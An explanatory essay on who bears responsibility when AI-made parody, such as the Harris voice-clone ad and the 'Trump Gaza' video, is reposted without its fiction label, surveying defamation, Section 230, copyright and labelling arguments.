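# Who is responsible when labelled AI fiction is reposted as fact

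## How a labelled fiction becomes a false report

People use artificial intelligence to make satire, parody and invented scenes in which real people seem to speak or act. Many label the work as fiction when they publish it, in a title, a caption or an on-screen notice. Others then repost it without the label, and some new viewers think it is real. Lawmakers, courts, technology companies and satirists disagree about who is responsible for that mistake.

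Synthetic fiction is image, audio or video that someone makes or alters with AI and offers as satire, parody, art or invention rather than as a record of events. Context stripping is copying a work without the label, caption, account name or setting that showed it to be fiction. Snopes uses the rating *Originated as Satire* for material from satirical sites that has lost some of its "satirical markings" and turned up elsewhere. The rating is broader than context stripping because it also covers written jokes and works that never had a label.

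### The Harris parody video

In late July 2024 Kamala Harris, then US vice president and the likely Democratic nominee for president, released a 79-second campaign advertisement. On July 26 Christopher Kohls, who posts conservative political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", published an altered version, about two minutes long, on X, YouTube and Rumble. He told Scripps News that it took him around 12 hours and that he used AI for the voice, but he did not name the software.

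In *【錯誤】網傳「民主黨總統提名人賀錦麗的競選影片」?*, 吳 (2024) compared the two films for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. The pictures match for the first ten seconds. After that, Kohls cut passages critical of Donald Trump and inserted real footage from 2022 in which Harris repeatedly refers to "the significance of the passage of time". He kept the "Harris for President" branding but replaced her narration with a clone of her voice, which thanks Joe Biden for exposing his senility, calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she doesn't know the first thing about running the country.

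Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". The label was in the text of his posts, not in the video.

Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns X and had endorsed Trump earlier that month, reached far more people. He shared the video the same day in a new post, with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Using the repost function would have kept Kohls's title with the video. Musk's post passed 130 million views on X's counter, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, though that figure doesn't show how many people watched to the end or believed what they heard.

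吳 found that Musk's post still credited the Mr Reagan account and that the credit linked to the post with PARODY in its title. People who didn't click the link saw a Harris advertisement with her logo and what sounded like her voice.

On July 28 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote on X that "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Musk replied that parody is legal in America, citing a professor whose invented name is a rude pun. By that night he had pinned Kohls's labelled post to his profile. Kohls answered his critics in a YouTube video the next morning, confirming that he had used AI and arguing that the film was obviously a parody, with or without a label. He told Scripps News that people who called it deceptive were looking for a way to attack Musk.

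Newsom signed the bill on September 17 and said that day that he did not care whether the target was Harris or Trump: "It was just wrong on every level" (Fox Business, *Newsom signs election 'deepfake' ban, Musk claps back resharing AI-altered video*). Within hours Musk shared the video again, remarking that it "Would be a shame if it went viral." This time the caption included the word PARODY, as Nguyễn (2024) reported in *2 of California's 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court*. Fox Business reported 40 million views, which must be for the captioned post, since the July post had long passed that number. A year later Newsom's own office was posting AI images that mocked Trump, and Reason's *Gavin Newsom Loves AI Satire Now* (2025) pointed out the irony. Newsom defended the posts by saying he was following the president's example, according to a news report in the AI Incident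 Database.

### From tool to viewer

*Information disorder*, a 2017 framework by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, divides its subject into agents, messages and interpreters. The Harris video had several agents, and each handled a different version of the same message.

The chain begins with the developer, the company that makes and offers the AI tool. The developer can have the tool add a machine-readable mark of AI origin, either signed metadata attached to the file or an invisible watermark in the sound or picture. Kohls never named his software, so it is unclear whether his audio ever had one. A mark can also be lost very early, since a creator who cuts a cloned voice into a longer film and saves the result as a new file may drop the metadata without noticing.

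The creator, here Kohls, decides where the label goes. When someone reposts the video file, a label in the picture goes with it unless it is cropped or covered, but a label in the original post's title does not. Slashdot's *Creator of Kamala Harris Parody Video Sues California Over Election 'Deepfake' Ban* reproduces a statement in which Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, accepted that Kohls had labelled the post but argued that the word "parody" on the video itself "avoids further misleading the public as the video is shared".

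The first post also gives a work context. Kohls's regular viewers knew what sort of thing he made, which partly served as a label. Strangers who see a copy lack that knowledge, and the name "Mr Reagan" wouldn't lead them to expect a joke, so they may not recognise one even if the copy keeps the account name.

Most labels are lost when a reposter, meaning anyone who publishes a copy of the fiction after its first publication, copies the work. A new post that embeds the video omits the original caption, as Musk's did. A download or screen recording can also omit the account name and metadata. By August the video had reached Chinese-language social media, where it circulated as Harris's official campaign video. Works made without AI can lose their labels in the same way. In September 2025 a parody account joked that "Fat Satan" had broken an escalator at the United Nations. Tereszcuk (2025),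 in *Fact Check*, found that a video then presented the line as the work of Newsom's real press office. The account name was the joke's only label, and the video left it out.

Platforms usually recommend what their users post as well as host it, so a clip can reach people who follow neither its creator nor the reposter. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* points out that newspaper readers can recognise a cartoon from the page it appears on, but a social media feed has few such cues. As people re-share satire, its audience loses track of who made it. Platforms can also restore missing context, as X does by letting volunteers attach a "community note" to a misleading post. Some volunteers proposed a note for Musk's post, but none had appeared when Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* (2024) reported about 130 million views. X's written policy banned manipulated media likely to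 deceive people and cause harm, with an exception for satire that did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

Whether the video caused such confusion depends on the viewer. Two people the Associated Press consulted at the time disagreed, and neither offered a measurement. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he thought the voice made the words more powerful. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most people would believe it, because the script repeated things they had already heard about her.

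Viewers can also become reposters. Donald Trump once mistook a story from the satirical site The Babylon Bee for real news and retweeted it. The story was about Twitter shutting down its whole network to slow bad news about Biden. The site's lawyers, Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues (2025), give this example in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*.

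### Neighbouring kinds of falsehood

Context stripping needs different remedies from other ways that false pictures and recordings spread, though they are easy to confuse. Some fakes are meant to deceive from the start, such as the audio clips that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. A rule that copies must keep their labels does little against someone who wants listeners to believe the recording.

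A reposter can mislead viewers without altering the video, either by putting a false caption on real footage or by removing the label from a parody. PolitiFact's *No, Gov. Gavin Newsom can't be seen slipping* dealt with a genuine clip of a man sliding down aeroplane stairs. Only the caption was false, since it named Newsom and news outlets identified the man as Senator Tommy Tuberville. A parody shows something that never happened, and removing its label takes away the accurate description of it.

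A chatbot's mistake is a different case, because nobody has offered a fiction. In June 2025 Newsom shared genuine photographs of troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. PolitiFact reported that ChatGPT and Grok wrongly told users the pictures came from Afghanistan in 2021, and that critics then accused him of passing off old images.

These borders are usually clear, but synthetic fiction is defined by what the maker presents the work as, and makers can be insincere. First Draft describes people who call a rumour satire so that they can dismiss any correction. One of its examples is a website that a Republican operative built in 2019 to look like Joe Biden's, with a parody notice at the foot of the page. Such a maker may be counting on context stripping to remove the label.

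### Three meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about the Harris video often go wrong because "responsible" can mean to blame for what happened, legally liable to pay for it, or under a duty to prevent it. Blame is a moral judgement about past conduct, while a duty to prevent falls on whoever is well placed to act, including people who have done nothing wrong.

If viewers were misled in July 2024, the obvious person to blame is Musk, who posted the video without its title. But Newsom objected to the manipulation of the voice, which Kohls had done. Musk and Kohls would both reply that no sensible viewer was misled.

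AB 2839, which Newsom signed in September, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue a person who had knowingly distributed it with malice. Chavez-Ochoa and colleagues read this as covering people who repost as well as people who post. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a set form, in large type, for the whole video. Kohls's title would not have been enough, so a creator who had told his audience the truth could have been sued. The statute exempted online services such as X. The law had little chance to operate, because Kohls sued on the day it was signed and Mendez (2025) struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

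There were at least four opinions about who should prevent a recurrence. Gail Pellerin, the bill's author, said creators should "just mark that video as digitally altered for parody purposes". Farid wanted the companies that sell voice-cloning tools to do more to stop misuse. Senator Amy Klobuchar demanded that X label the clip. A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label more of it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. That law would have put the duty on X, which had neither made the film nor written the caption.

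Musk's case is more complicated than an ordinary reposter's because he both wrote a post and owned the platform that carried it. Even if he is to blame for what he posted, that does not settle what X owed its readers.

### The legal ideas

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to anyone other than the person it concerns, so a post to a dozen followers is a publication. A repost usually is too, because the law generally treats people who repeat a statement as if they had made it.

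Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. A parody that no reasonable viewer would take as fact is not defamatory, so losing its label can change whether a film is defamatory as well as how it affects viewers. American public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Turley (2024) recounts that the Supreme Court extended this test in 1967 to "false light" claims over reports on matters of public interest. A reposter who honestly believed the clip was real would be hard to hold liable under that test.

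A safe harbour is a rule that protects an intermediary from liability for what others post, sometimes with conditions. The California court used the phrase differently, for AB 2839's exemption of labelled parody. In the United States, the main protection for platforms is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A platform does not lose this protection by leaving a post up after a complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that the challengers to AB 2655 relied on Section 230 and won.

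There are five main views on who is responsible when people mistake labelled fiction for fact. The first holds the reposter responsible for publishing the copy that misled people. The second holds the creator responsible because they could have put the label inside the work, and satirists object strongly to this. The third holds the developer responsible because its tool made the likeness possible. The fourth holds the platform responsible because it spread the copy and could have corrected it. The fifth divides responsibility among all of them, according to what each knew and could have done.

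## The case for holding the reposter responsible

Kohls labelled his Harris video a parody in its title. Anyone who saw the title could see that the video was fiction, so any mistake began later, when others published copies without it. The case against the reposter is that they present as real a video that its creator labelled as fiction, when copying the title would have taken a few seconds.

### Intervening acts

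The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this kind of argument its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They studied how judges and ordinary speakers decide which of several contributors caused a harm. They concluded that a later person's act normally breaks the causal link to an earlier one if it was free, deliberate, informed and intended to bring about the harm. For example, a shopkeeper who sells matches does not cause a barn fire that a customer sets deliberately, even though the fire would not have happened without the sale.

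Someone who crops the word "parody" out of a film has read it. If they then pass the film off as real, all of Hart and Honoré's conditions hold and responsibility moves to them. Someone who later finds the cropped copy and shares it in good faith does not know it is fiction. Hart and Honoré treated acts done in ignorance as less than fully voluntary, so an honest share does not break the causal chain, and the blame goes back to the last person who knew the truth. Under their principle, the person who removed the label is responsible and most of those who shared the film afterwards are not. Even the person who removed the label may be excused if they left the title off because they thought the joke was obvious, since that is careless and Hart and Honoré were describing people who intend the result.

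Hart and Honoré also recognised that some people have a duty to guard against what others may do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the English Court of Appeal still made the decorator pay, because he had a duty to secure the house. Lawmakers who want creators to put labels inside the picture can reason the same way, since people who post online know that captions get lost. A satirist can answer that the decorator's duty came from his contract with the client, and that satirists have no agreement with strangers who later see a copy. Hart and Honoré's principle gives a good reason to blame only the reposter if the creator had no such duty, but it can't settle whether the creator had one.

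### Whether sharing is asserting

The argument also assumes that the reposter claimed something. Many reposters add no words, and Musk's comment, "This is amazing", did not describe the film as a real advertisement.

Regina Rini argued in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017) that sharing a story on social media is a form of testimony, but a "bent" one, because users have not agreed on what a share commits them to. Readers often take a friend's post as the friend's word that the story is true. If the story turns out to be false, the friend can say that a share is not an endorsement. Sharers therefore get the credibility of an assertion without the accountability that usually comes with it.

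Other philosophers think sharing is a different kind of act. In a 2021 paper, Neri Marsili compared retweeting to quotation, in which the user points to someone else's words without vouching for them. Some compare sharing to gossip, which people pass on to socialise as much as to inform. If these philosophers are right, the reposter's wrong is something other than lying.

But these accounts apply best to the repost button, which keeps a parody's label attached. A copy with the label removed is usually a new post by the uploader. It shows no other speaker, and viewers have no sign that the uploader is quoting. A philosopher could deny that retweets are assertions and still hold the uploader responsible for what the film appears to show.

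Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken reach a similar result by looking at how the people who spread a story treat it. They argue that fake news needs neither a deceptive originator nor a deceived reader, whereas Rini and several others had defined it partly by what its producers intended. On Pepp and her colleagues' view, a parody made in good faith can become fake news once people circulate it as reporting. Their account describes how a group behaves, though, and a court could not decide from it alone which member of the group should pay.

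### Republication and the missing antidote

Defamation law puts much of this view into practice. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of American common law that courts often follow. Under section 558, a claimant must prove a defamatory statement, its publication, fault amounting at least to negligence, and in some cases a specific loss. Under the republication rule in section 578, people who repeat a libel are responsible for it unless they only delivered or transmitted it, as a telephone company does.

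Normally this rule lets the victim sue both the person who started a rumour and the person who repeated it. But when someone reposts a parody without its label, the original may not have been defamatory at all, because an English court must read the harmful part of a publication together with any part that corrects it. Lawyers call this principle "bane and antidote".

In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the idea to faked pictures in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers*. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played a married couple in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The *News of the World* printed photographs that seemed to show them having sex, under a suggestive headline. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had put the actors' faces on the bodies of pornographic models without the actors' knowledge. The actors accepted that anyone who read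 the article would understand this, but argued that many readers looked only at the headline and pictures. The judges ruled against them, holding that a publication has a single meaning, the one an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from the whole of it.

Suppose a reader had cut out the photographs and pinned them to a noticeboard without the article. The noticeboard would be a new publication, and a court would judge it by what was on it. People who saw it would conclude that two actors had posed for pornography. The newspaper had a defence because it printed the explanation, and the reader would lose that defence by leaving the explanation out. By the same reasoning, someone who strips the label from AI fiction is the first person to publish anything defamatory, so they can't plead that they only repeated someone else's libel.

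Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, added a warning that weakens the creator's position a little. He said that newspapers that print defamatory headlines are playing with fire, and that ordinary readers might miss a correction far down the article or on another page. A label that viewers reach only by clicking a link, like the one behind the credit in Musk's post, resembles such a correction, as does a small notice at the end of a long film.

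### Section 230 and the ordinary user

In England a defamation claimant must show serious harm to reputation, but no statute gives individual users a general immunity for what they repost. In the United States, Section 230 does. It is best known for protecting platforms, but its text covers any "provider or user" of an online service, and courts have applied it to individual users.

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Rosenthal had posted someone else's article to two newsgroups, and a man it criticised sued her. The judges conceded that there might be reasons to treat individuals more strictly than companies, since an individual doesn't face millions of posts by other people and is more likely to spread a libel out of malice. But Congress had protected any "user", and the judges saw no basis for limiting that protection to people who receive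 or screen material. They also rejected a dissenting federal judge's proposal to deny protection to anyone who actively selects an item for publication, reasoning that choosing what to publish is part of a publisher's role, which Congress had exempted from liability.

The rule covers ordinary people who repost. In *Debbie Banaian v. Ann Elizabeth Bascom & a* (Hantz Marconi, 2022), a student had altered a teacher's page on the school website to suggest falsely that she wanted sex with pupils and their parents. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and several people retweeted it. The teacher could not work for about six months. Her lawyers argued that "user" in the rule meant institutions such as libraries and colleges, which gave many people their first access to the internet. The New Hampshire Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that the retweeters were immune.

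After *Barrett*, a person whom an online post defames can generally recover only from its original source. The victim of an ordinary libel therefore has someone to sue, at least in principle, but the victim of a parody reposted without its label may not. The creator published a labelled joke, which is not defamatory, and the reposter would be immune for passing on another person's work. Whether this gap exists depends on when courts still count a work as another person's.

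### The material contribution test

Section 230 protects people only for information that someone else provided, and not if they are responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2008), the federal appeals court for the western states considered what "developing" means. The defendant's website matched people looking for rooms with people who had them. It required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and filtered the listings by those answers. Chief Judge Kozinski wrote that a website loses its immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of what it publishes. The court therefore held that the site was not immune for its compulsory questions and filters, but was immune for an optional box in which subscribers could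 write whatever they liked.

One of Kozinski's illustrations comes close to context stripping. An editor who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length is still immune if the edits are unrelated to what makes the message unlawful. But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal a painting turns an innocent message into a libel and is liable for it. A parody label works much like that "not", because viewers can learn from it that the politician did not say these words. A reposter who crops it out makes the same change as Kozinski's editor.

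*Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, a 2022 Fourth Circuit decision, strengthens the argument. The claimants alleged that a company selling background reports based on court records had left out how criminal charges ended and added its own summaries, so that one man seemed to have been convicted on charges that prosecutors had dropped. The records were accurate when the company got them. The judges held that omissions like these, if proved, went beyond a publisher's ordinary editing because the company itself had introduced the falsehood. They compared such a company to someone who cuts letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note, which is hardly editing the magazine. *O’Kroley v. Fastcase, et al*, a 2016 ruling from another appeals court, is consistent with this reasoning. A man complained that a Google search result put his name next to the words "indecency with a child", with only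 an ellipsis between them. Google was immune partly because the ellipsis was already in the text it had copied.

A defendant would have several replies. Kozinski's editor changed the message, whereas many reposters never alter the film. They upload it without copying the title, which a court might see as failing to add something rather than deleting it. The editorial functions that courts protect include altering content as well as choosing it. The *Barrett* judges remarked that every republication transforms its material in some sense. Kozinski wanted close cases to go to the defendant, for fear that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". *Henderson* concerned allegations not yet proved, against a company that had written new text as well as cutting the old.

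The defendant's side gets its best recent support from a May 2026 ruling, *Eizenga v. MediaLab*. An anonymous account called Rain Drops Media had published a video suggesting that a man named Eizenga had beaten a young social media influencer. The entertainment site WorldStarHipHop reposted it under a nearly identical caption, adding the words "CYCLE OF ABUSE", the word "allegedly" and a tag about domestic violence. The court dismissed Eizenga's claim, calling the changes minor and noting that the site had not altered the video. In *WorldStarHipHop Gets Section 230 Dismissal* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed section 230 for two decades, doubts that all courts would agree. He thinks another judge could have treated the new headline and tags as the site's own speech. He was also surprised that the court did not address the fact that WorldStarHipHop seems to have downloaded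 the file and uploaded it again. It has been unclear for about twenty years whether a file reposted this way is still information "provided by another", and most clips that have lost their AI labels are reposted this way.

In *Eizenga*, Rain Drops Media's version already made the accusation, and WorldStarHipHop's changes did not alter it. A labelled parody, by contrast, makes no accusation until someone removes the label. The argument for liability therefore seems stronger than the argument against it where a reposter knowingly removes a label that was part of the film. It is much weaker where the label was only in a caption that the reposter never copied. None of these decisions involved a parody.

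Adding a false caption is easier to judge, because the caption is the reposter's own statement. *La Liberte v. Reid* (Jacobs, 2020) concerned a photograph of a woman facing a teenage boy at a council meeting. The first person to post it wrote that unnamed people had shouted racist remarks at the boy. The television presenter Joy Reid retweeted that post, and later the same day published the picture again with her own text, which attributed the remarks to the woman. The boy said that their conversation had been civil. Reid argued that she was only repeating what others had posted, but Judge Jacobs refused her immunity for the new post. If a claimant could sue only the first defamer, he wrote, an obscure user's post would let everybody else "pile on without consequence". The court did not decide whether a plain retweet is protected, or whether copying another user's post word for word without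 credit is.

Small differences in wording and format can therefore decide a case. Techdirt's *Section 230, Which Donald Trump Wants Repealed, Protects Donald Trump For Retweeting* (2024) describes a ruling on posts that accused Eric Coomer, an executive at the voting machine company Dominion, of boasting that he had made sure Trump would lose. Eric Trump's post was protected because he took every word from the article he shared. Goldman's *Section 230 Protects Retweeting* (2022) contrasts a plain retweet with a quote-tweet that lost protection because its author added new material. In a more recent case, *Winer v. Mohammed*, an organisation may have become co-author of an Instagram post just by accepting an invitation to appear as its collaborator, according to Goldman's *Collaborators Using the ‘Instagram Collabs’ Feature May Forego a Section 230 Defense*. By the same logic, a reposter who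 writes "Harris's new advertisement" above a parody makes their own false statement, while one who uploads it with a laughing emoji has a good chance of immunity.

Someone who reposts a disputed clip might also have to go through a whole lawsuit before a higher court considers whether section 230 immunity should have stopped it. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticises an August decision against Meta by the Ninth Circuit, which also decided the Roommates case. The court held that a defendant who loses an early argument for section 230 immunity can't appeal at once. The EFF warns that the ruling affects internet users as well as companies.

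### Limits of defamation

Most fiction mistaken for fact defames nobody. An invented flood, an invented rescue or a fake speech that makes a politician look good can mislead millions without harming anyone's reputation. The viewers who were fooled cannot sue for defamation, because only the person the statement is about can.

Where there is a claimant, the fault rules protect honest sharers. Harris, as a public figure, would have had to prove that a sharer knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was. A private person needs to prove only negligence, so it mattered that Judge Jacobs found the woman in the photograph to be a private figure, even though she had spoken at several public meetings. These rules match Hart and Honoré's distinction fairly well. Someone who cropped out a label has plainly seen it, which is good evidence of knowledge. The thousands who shared the cropped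 copy afterwards did most of the spreading, but few of them would be liable.

The person who did the cropping may also be impossible to find. Rain Drops Media, whose video had about four million views on X, was an anonymous persona. Eizenga could not easily identify the original poster, and his claim against an identifiable company failed because that poster had made the accusation first. Public law does little to solve these problems. California's AB 2839 would have covered some knowing reposters of election content, but the court struck it down, and the EU's AI Act places no specific duty on people who repost.

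### The "Trump Gaza" video

A reposter can also change what a work means without making a clearly false statement. On February 4, 2025, President Trump suggested that the United States could relocate Palestinians from Gaza and build a "Riviera of the Middle East" there. Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, who run a production company in Los Angeles, made a film about the idea in eight hours while trying out an AI video tool called Arcana. It showed Gaza as a beach resort, with bearded dancers in bikinis, Elon Musk eating pita, dollar bills falling on children and a golden statue of Trump. According to Fortune (2025), the friends who first saw it all understood it as satire. Vromen took it off his Instagram page after about three hours. He told NBC News that some brands had not understood the context, and Avital told The Independent that he had persuaded Vromen to remove it because it might be insensitive.

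Nearly three weeks later Trump posted the film on his Truth Social account. FOX 13's *Trump shares apparent AI video offering ‘what's next’ for Gaza* reported that he posted it at 11:51 p.m. on February 25 without adding a comment. The makers did not know how he got it. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, who denied passing it on.

Few viewers could have mistaken the film for footage of a real resort, but they could have mistaken whose message it was. In *No more tunnels, no more fear, Trump Gaza is finally here*, Pickett described the post as the president "advertising his postwar Gaza proposal", and the song, which celebrates "Trump's Gaza", would suit an advertisement as well as a joke. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* argues that posts like this, including the Gaza resort, offer Trump's followers a reality they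 would like to believe in. If so, asking whether the post asserted something false misses most of its effect. Avital told The Independent that satire depends on "what context you bring to it", and that here there was none.

The makers' own account complicates the story. In the full NBC interview, carried in NBC Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, Vromen said that the film had "mixed intentions". It was meant both to react to astonishing news and to suggest that there might be a vision behind it. He thought Trump's proposal was one of the few forward-looking ideas for the region. Trump's post therefore kept only one of the film's two meanings. The makers also mentioned no written label. The first viewers knew it was a joke because they knew the people who had sent it to them, and no reposter could have passed on that familiarity.

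Jonathan Yunger, the head of the company that makes Arcana, made the intervening-act argument in lay terms. He told NBC that artists will express themselves and that what people do with the results "is up to them". But Avital said in BBC News' *Creator of viral AI Trump Gaza video warns of possible dangers* that the clip showed the danger of convincing fakes. In Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*, he called for a ban on using the technology for political purposes, which would have stopped his own film as well as Trump's use of it.

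### The creator's own claims

Vromen told NBC that Trump had "stolen our content". That is a copyright complaint, and section 230 would not block it because the section does not limit intellectual property law. Similarly, Goldman says that downloading and re-uploading the video in *Eizenga* raised copyright concerns, but the man accused in the video was not entitled to enforce the copyright.

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act could apply to some cases of context stripping. It forbids removing "copyright management information" from a work without permission, or distributing copies while knowing that someone has done so. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. This information includes a work's title, its author's name and the terms for using it. A title such as "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" would seem to qualify, while a separate notice reading "satire" or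 "made with AI" might not. The claimant must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide copyright infringement, so fooling viewers about whether an event happened is not enough. A reposter could also argue that there was no infringement, because their use was fair or the platform's terms allowed it.

AI also makes it harder to bring a copyright claim against a reposter, because some AI-made material has no copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to receive American copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing prompts does not generally make someone the author of the output, though people can hold copyright in what they write themselves and in their selection and arrangement of AI-made material. Avital and Vromen probably have a claim to the editing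 of their film, even if they own none of its individual images. Kohls wrote a script and edited his film himself, but he built it on Harris's advertisement, so his rights would cover only what he added, and only if his use of the advertisement was lawful.

The moral right of integrity fits the complaint better. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can object to distortion of their work, or other derogatory action in relation to it, that would harm their honour or reputation. The United States grants this right only for a narrow class of visual art that excludes films. Britain's 1988 copyright act grants it to film directors, but they must show an addition, deletion or alteration, and leaving out a caption that was never part of the film may not count. The act also excludes computer-generated works with no human author.

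French courts have been more willing to protect a work's purpose. In 1948 Twentieth Century-Fox used music by Shostakovich, Prokofiev and other Soviet composers in *The Iron Curtain*, an anti-Soviet spy film. A New York court rejected the composers' complaint. In 1953 a Paris appeal court upheld a complaint brought on their behalf, although nobody had changed the notes. Avital and Vromen have the same kind of grievance, and a French judge might well take it seriously if they could prove enough human authorship.

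These rights belong to the creator, who may not want to use them. Kohls, for example, defended Musk and sued California. Creators can also give permission in advance, and a creator who labels a fake hoping that others will remove the label would have good reason to give it.

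## The case for making creators label their fiction

Moral rights let some creators object when a copy distorts their work, but on the second main view, creators also owe something to the people who will see the copies. Anyone who publishes a realistic film of a politician saying things she never said knows that strangers will copy it and that captions get lost. The creator can put a notice in the picture before publishing, which takes much less effort than correcting the copies afterwards.

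People who think creators should label their fiction can still blame Musk for what he posted, because their view is about who should prevent the mistake. Hart and Honoré's principle leaves open whether creators have a duty like that of the decorator who left his client's house unlocked. The main reasons for saying they do are that creators can foresee the mistake and can easily label their work.

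### Foresight and cost

Kohls could have added the word "parody" on screen in the Harris video in a few minutes, and Musk's copy would also have shown it unless Musk had cropped or covered it. Correcting the copies was much harder once they had spread to other sites and languages.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a satirist publishes fifty clips a year with labels in their captions, and one loses its label and misleads 100,000 people. If adding an on-screen notice takes ten minutes, a little over eight hours of work a year would keep most of those people from being misled. The calculation changes if the notice spoils the joke, as satirists say it does.

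A single notice in the picture covers every copy that leaves the picture whole. A label in the title survives only if every reposter copies it, and one careless reposter can mislead millions, even though copying a title takes less effort than adding a notice. The creator also knows for certain that the film is fiction, while a reposter may not. Whoever removes a label knows too, but is often impossible to find.

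The argument is weaker when the creator had little reason to expect the work to be copied. Avital and Vromen could hardly have predicted that the president would post their Gaza film. Still, they could have added a notice as easily as Kohls could, and creators can rarely tell in advance which clips will spread.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, says in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. If they have that right, creators owe them the information even when hardly anyone would be fooled.

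### Repetition that the speaker could foresee

Judges in defamation cases have long had to decide when people are responsible for others repeating their words. In *McManus & Ors v Beckham* (2002), Lord Justice Waller of the English Court of Appeal traced the history back to *Ward v Weeks* (1830), in which a man named Bryce repeated a slander to someone who then refused to trust its victim. The judges held that the original speaker was not responsible for Bryce's repetition, because Bryce was a "free agent" whom he did not control. Hart and Honoré later stated the same idea in their principle about voluntary acts.

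*Speight v Gosnay* (1891) set out when a speaker is liable for other people's repetition of a slander. The defendant had slandered a woman to her mother, who told the woman, who then told a man named Galloway. The claim failed, but Lord Justice Lopes said it could have succeeded if the defendant had authorised the repetition, if he had intended it, if it was the natural consequence of what he said, or if the listener had a moral obligation to pass it on. Nobody has shown that Kohls authorised or intended Musk's version, and Musk had no moral obligation to publish it. A claimant would have to argue that a repost without the title was the natural consequence of posting a realistic political film on X.

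In *Slipper v British Broadcasting Corporation* (1991), a retired detective sued the BBC over a film about him and wanted his damages to reflect newspaper reviews that had repeated its portrayal. The BBC replied that the reviewers had acted independently. The judges refused to strike out that part of the claim because they thought a jury should decide questions such as whether the BBC had invited the reviews and could have foreseen their contents. Lord Justice Bingham observed that defamatory statements tend to "percolate through underground channels". A creator who posts a clip on a platform with a share button invites copies in much the same way that a broadcaster invites reviews, although a critic repeats what the film conveyed, while a copy without the fiction label conveys something different from the original.

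The *McManus* case began in a shop in Kent that sold signed memorabilia. Its owners alleged that in March 2001 the singer Victoria Beckham loudly told customers that a photograph with her husband's autograph was a fake, and so was everything else on sale. Newspapers reported the quarrel, and the owners claimed to have lost £37,225 in turnover over the next four months. A judge struck out the parts of their claim that relied on the press coverage, but the Court of Appeal restored them.

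Waller worried that "foreseeable" was too loose a test, since almost any gossip may foreseeably travel. He suggested that a speaker should be liable if she knew that the press was likely to report what she said and repeat the slander, or if a reasonable person in her position would have seen "a significant risk" of that happening and adding to the damage. The appeal court decided only that the owners could put their case to a jury.

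To explain his test, Waller quoted Lord Reid's judgment in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a case about a harbour fire. Reid wrote that a reasonable person weighs a risk against the difficulty of removing it, and ignores even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. This is close to the argument that creators should label their fiction because doing so takes little effort. Someone who makes realistic political parodies for a large following runs a significant risk that copies will circulate without a label, and can reduce that risk in a few minutes.

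The American rule is similar. Under section 576 of the Restatement, people who publish a libel or slander are responsible for particular losses caused by its repetition only if the person who repeated it was privileged to do so, the original publisher authorised or intended the repetition, or the repetition was reasonably to be expected. Section 230 would not protect the creator, because the creator made the film.

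A claimant could therefore often show that a bare repost was foreseeable. The claim would still usually fail, because all these rules depend on the original being defamatory. Waller allowed the shop owners to rely on articles that repeated only part of the alleged slander, but said that articles repeating none of it would not count. A labelled parody contains no accusation for a bare copy to repeat.

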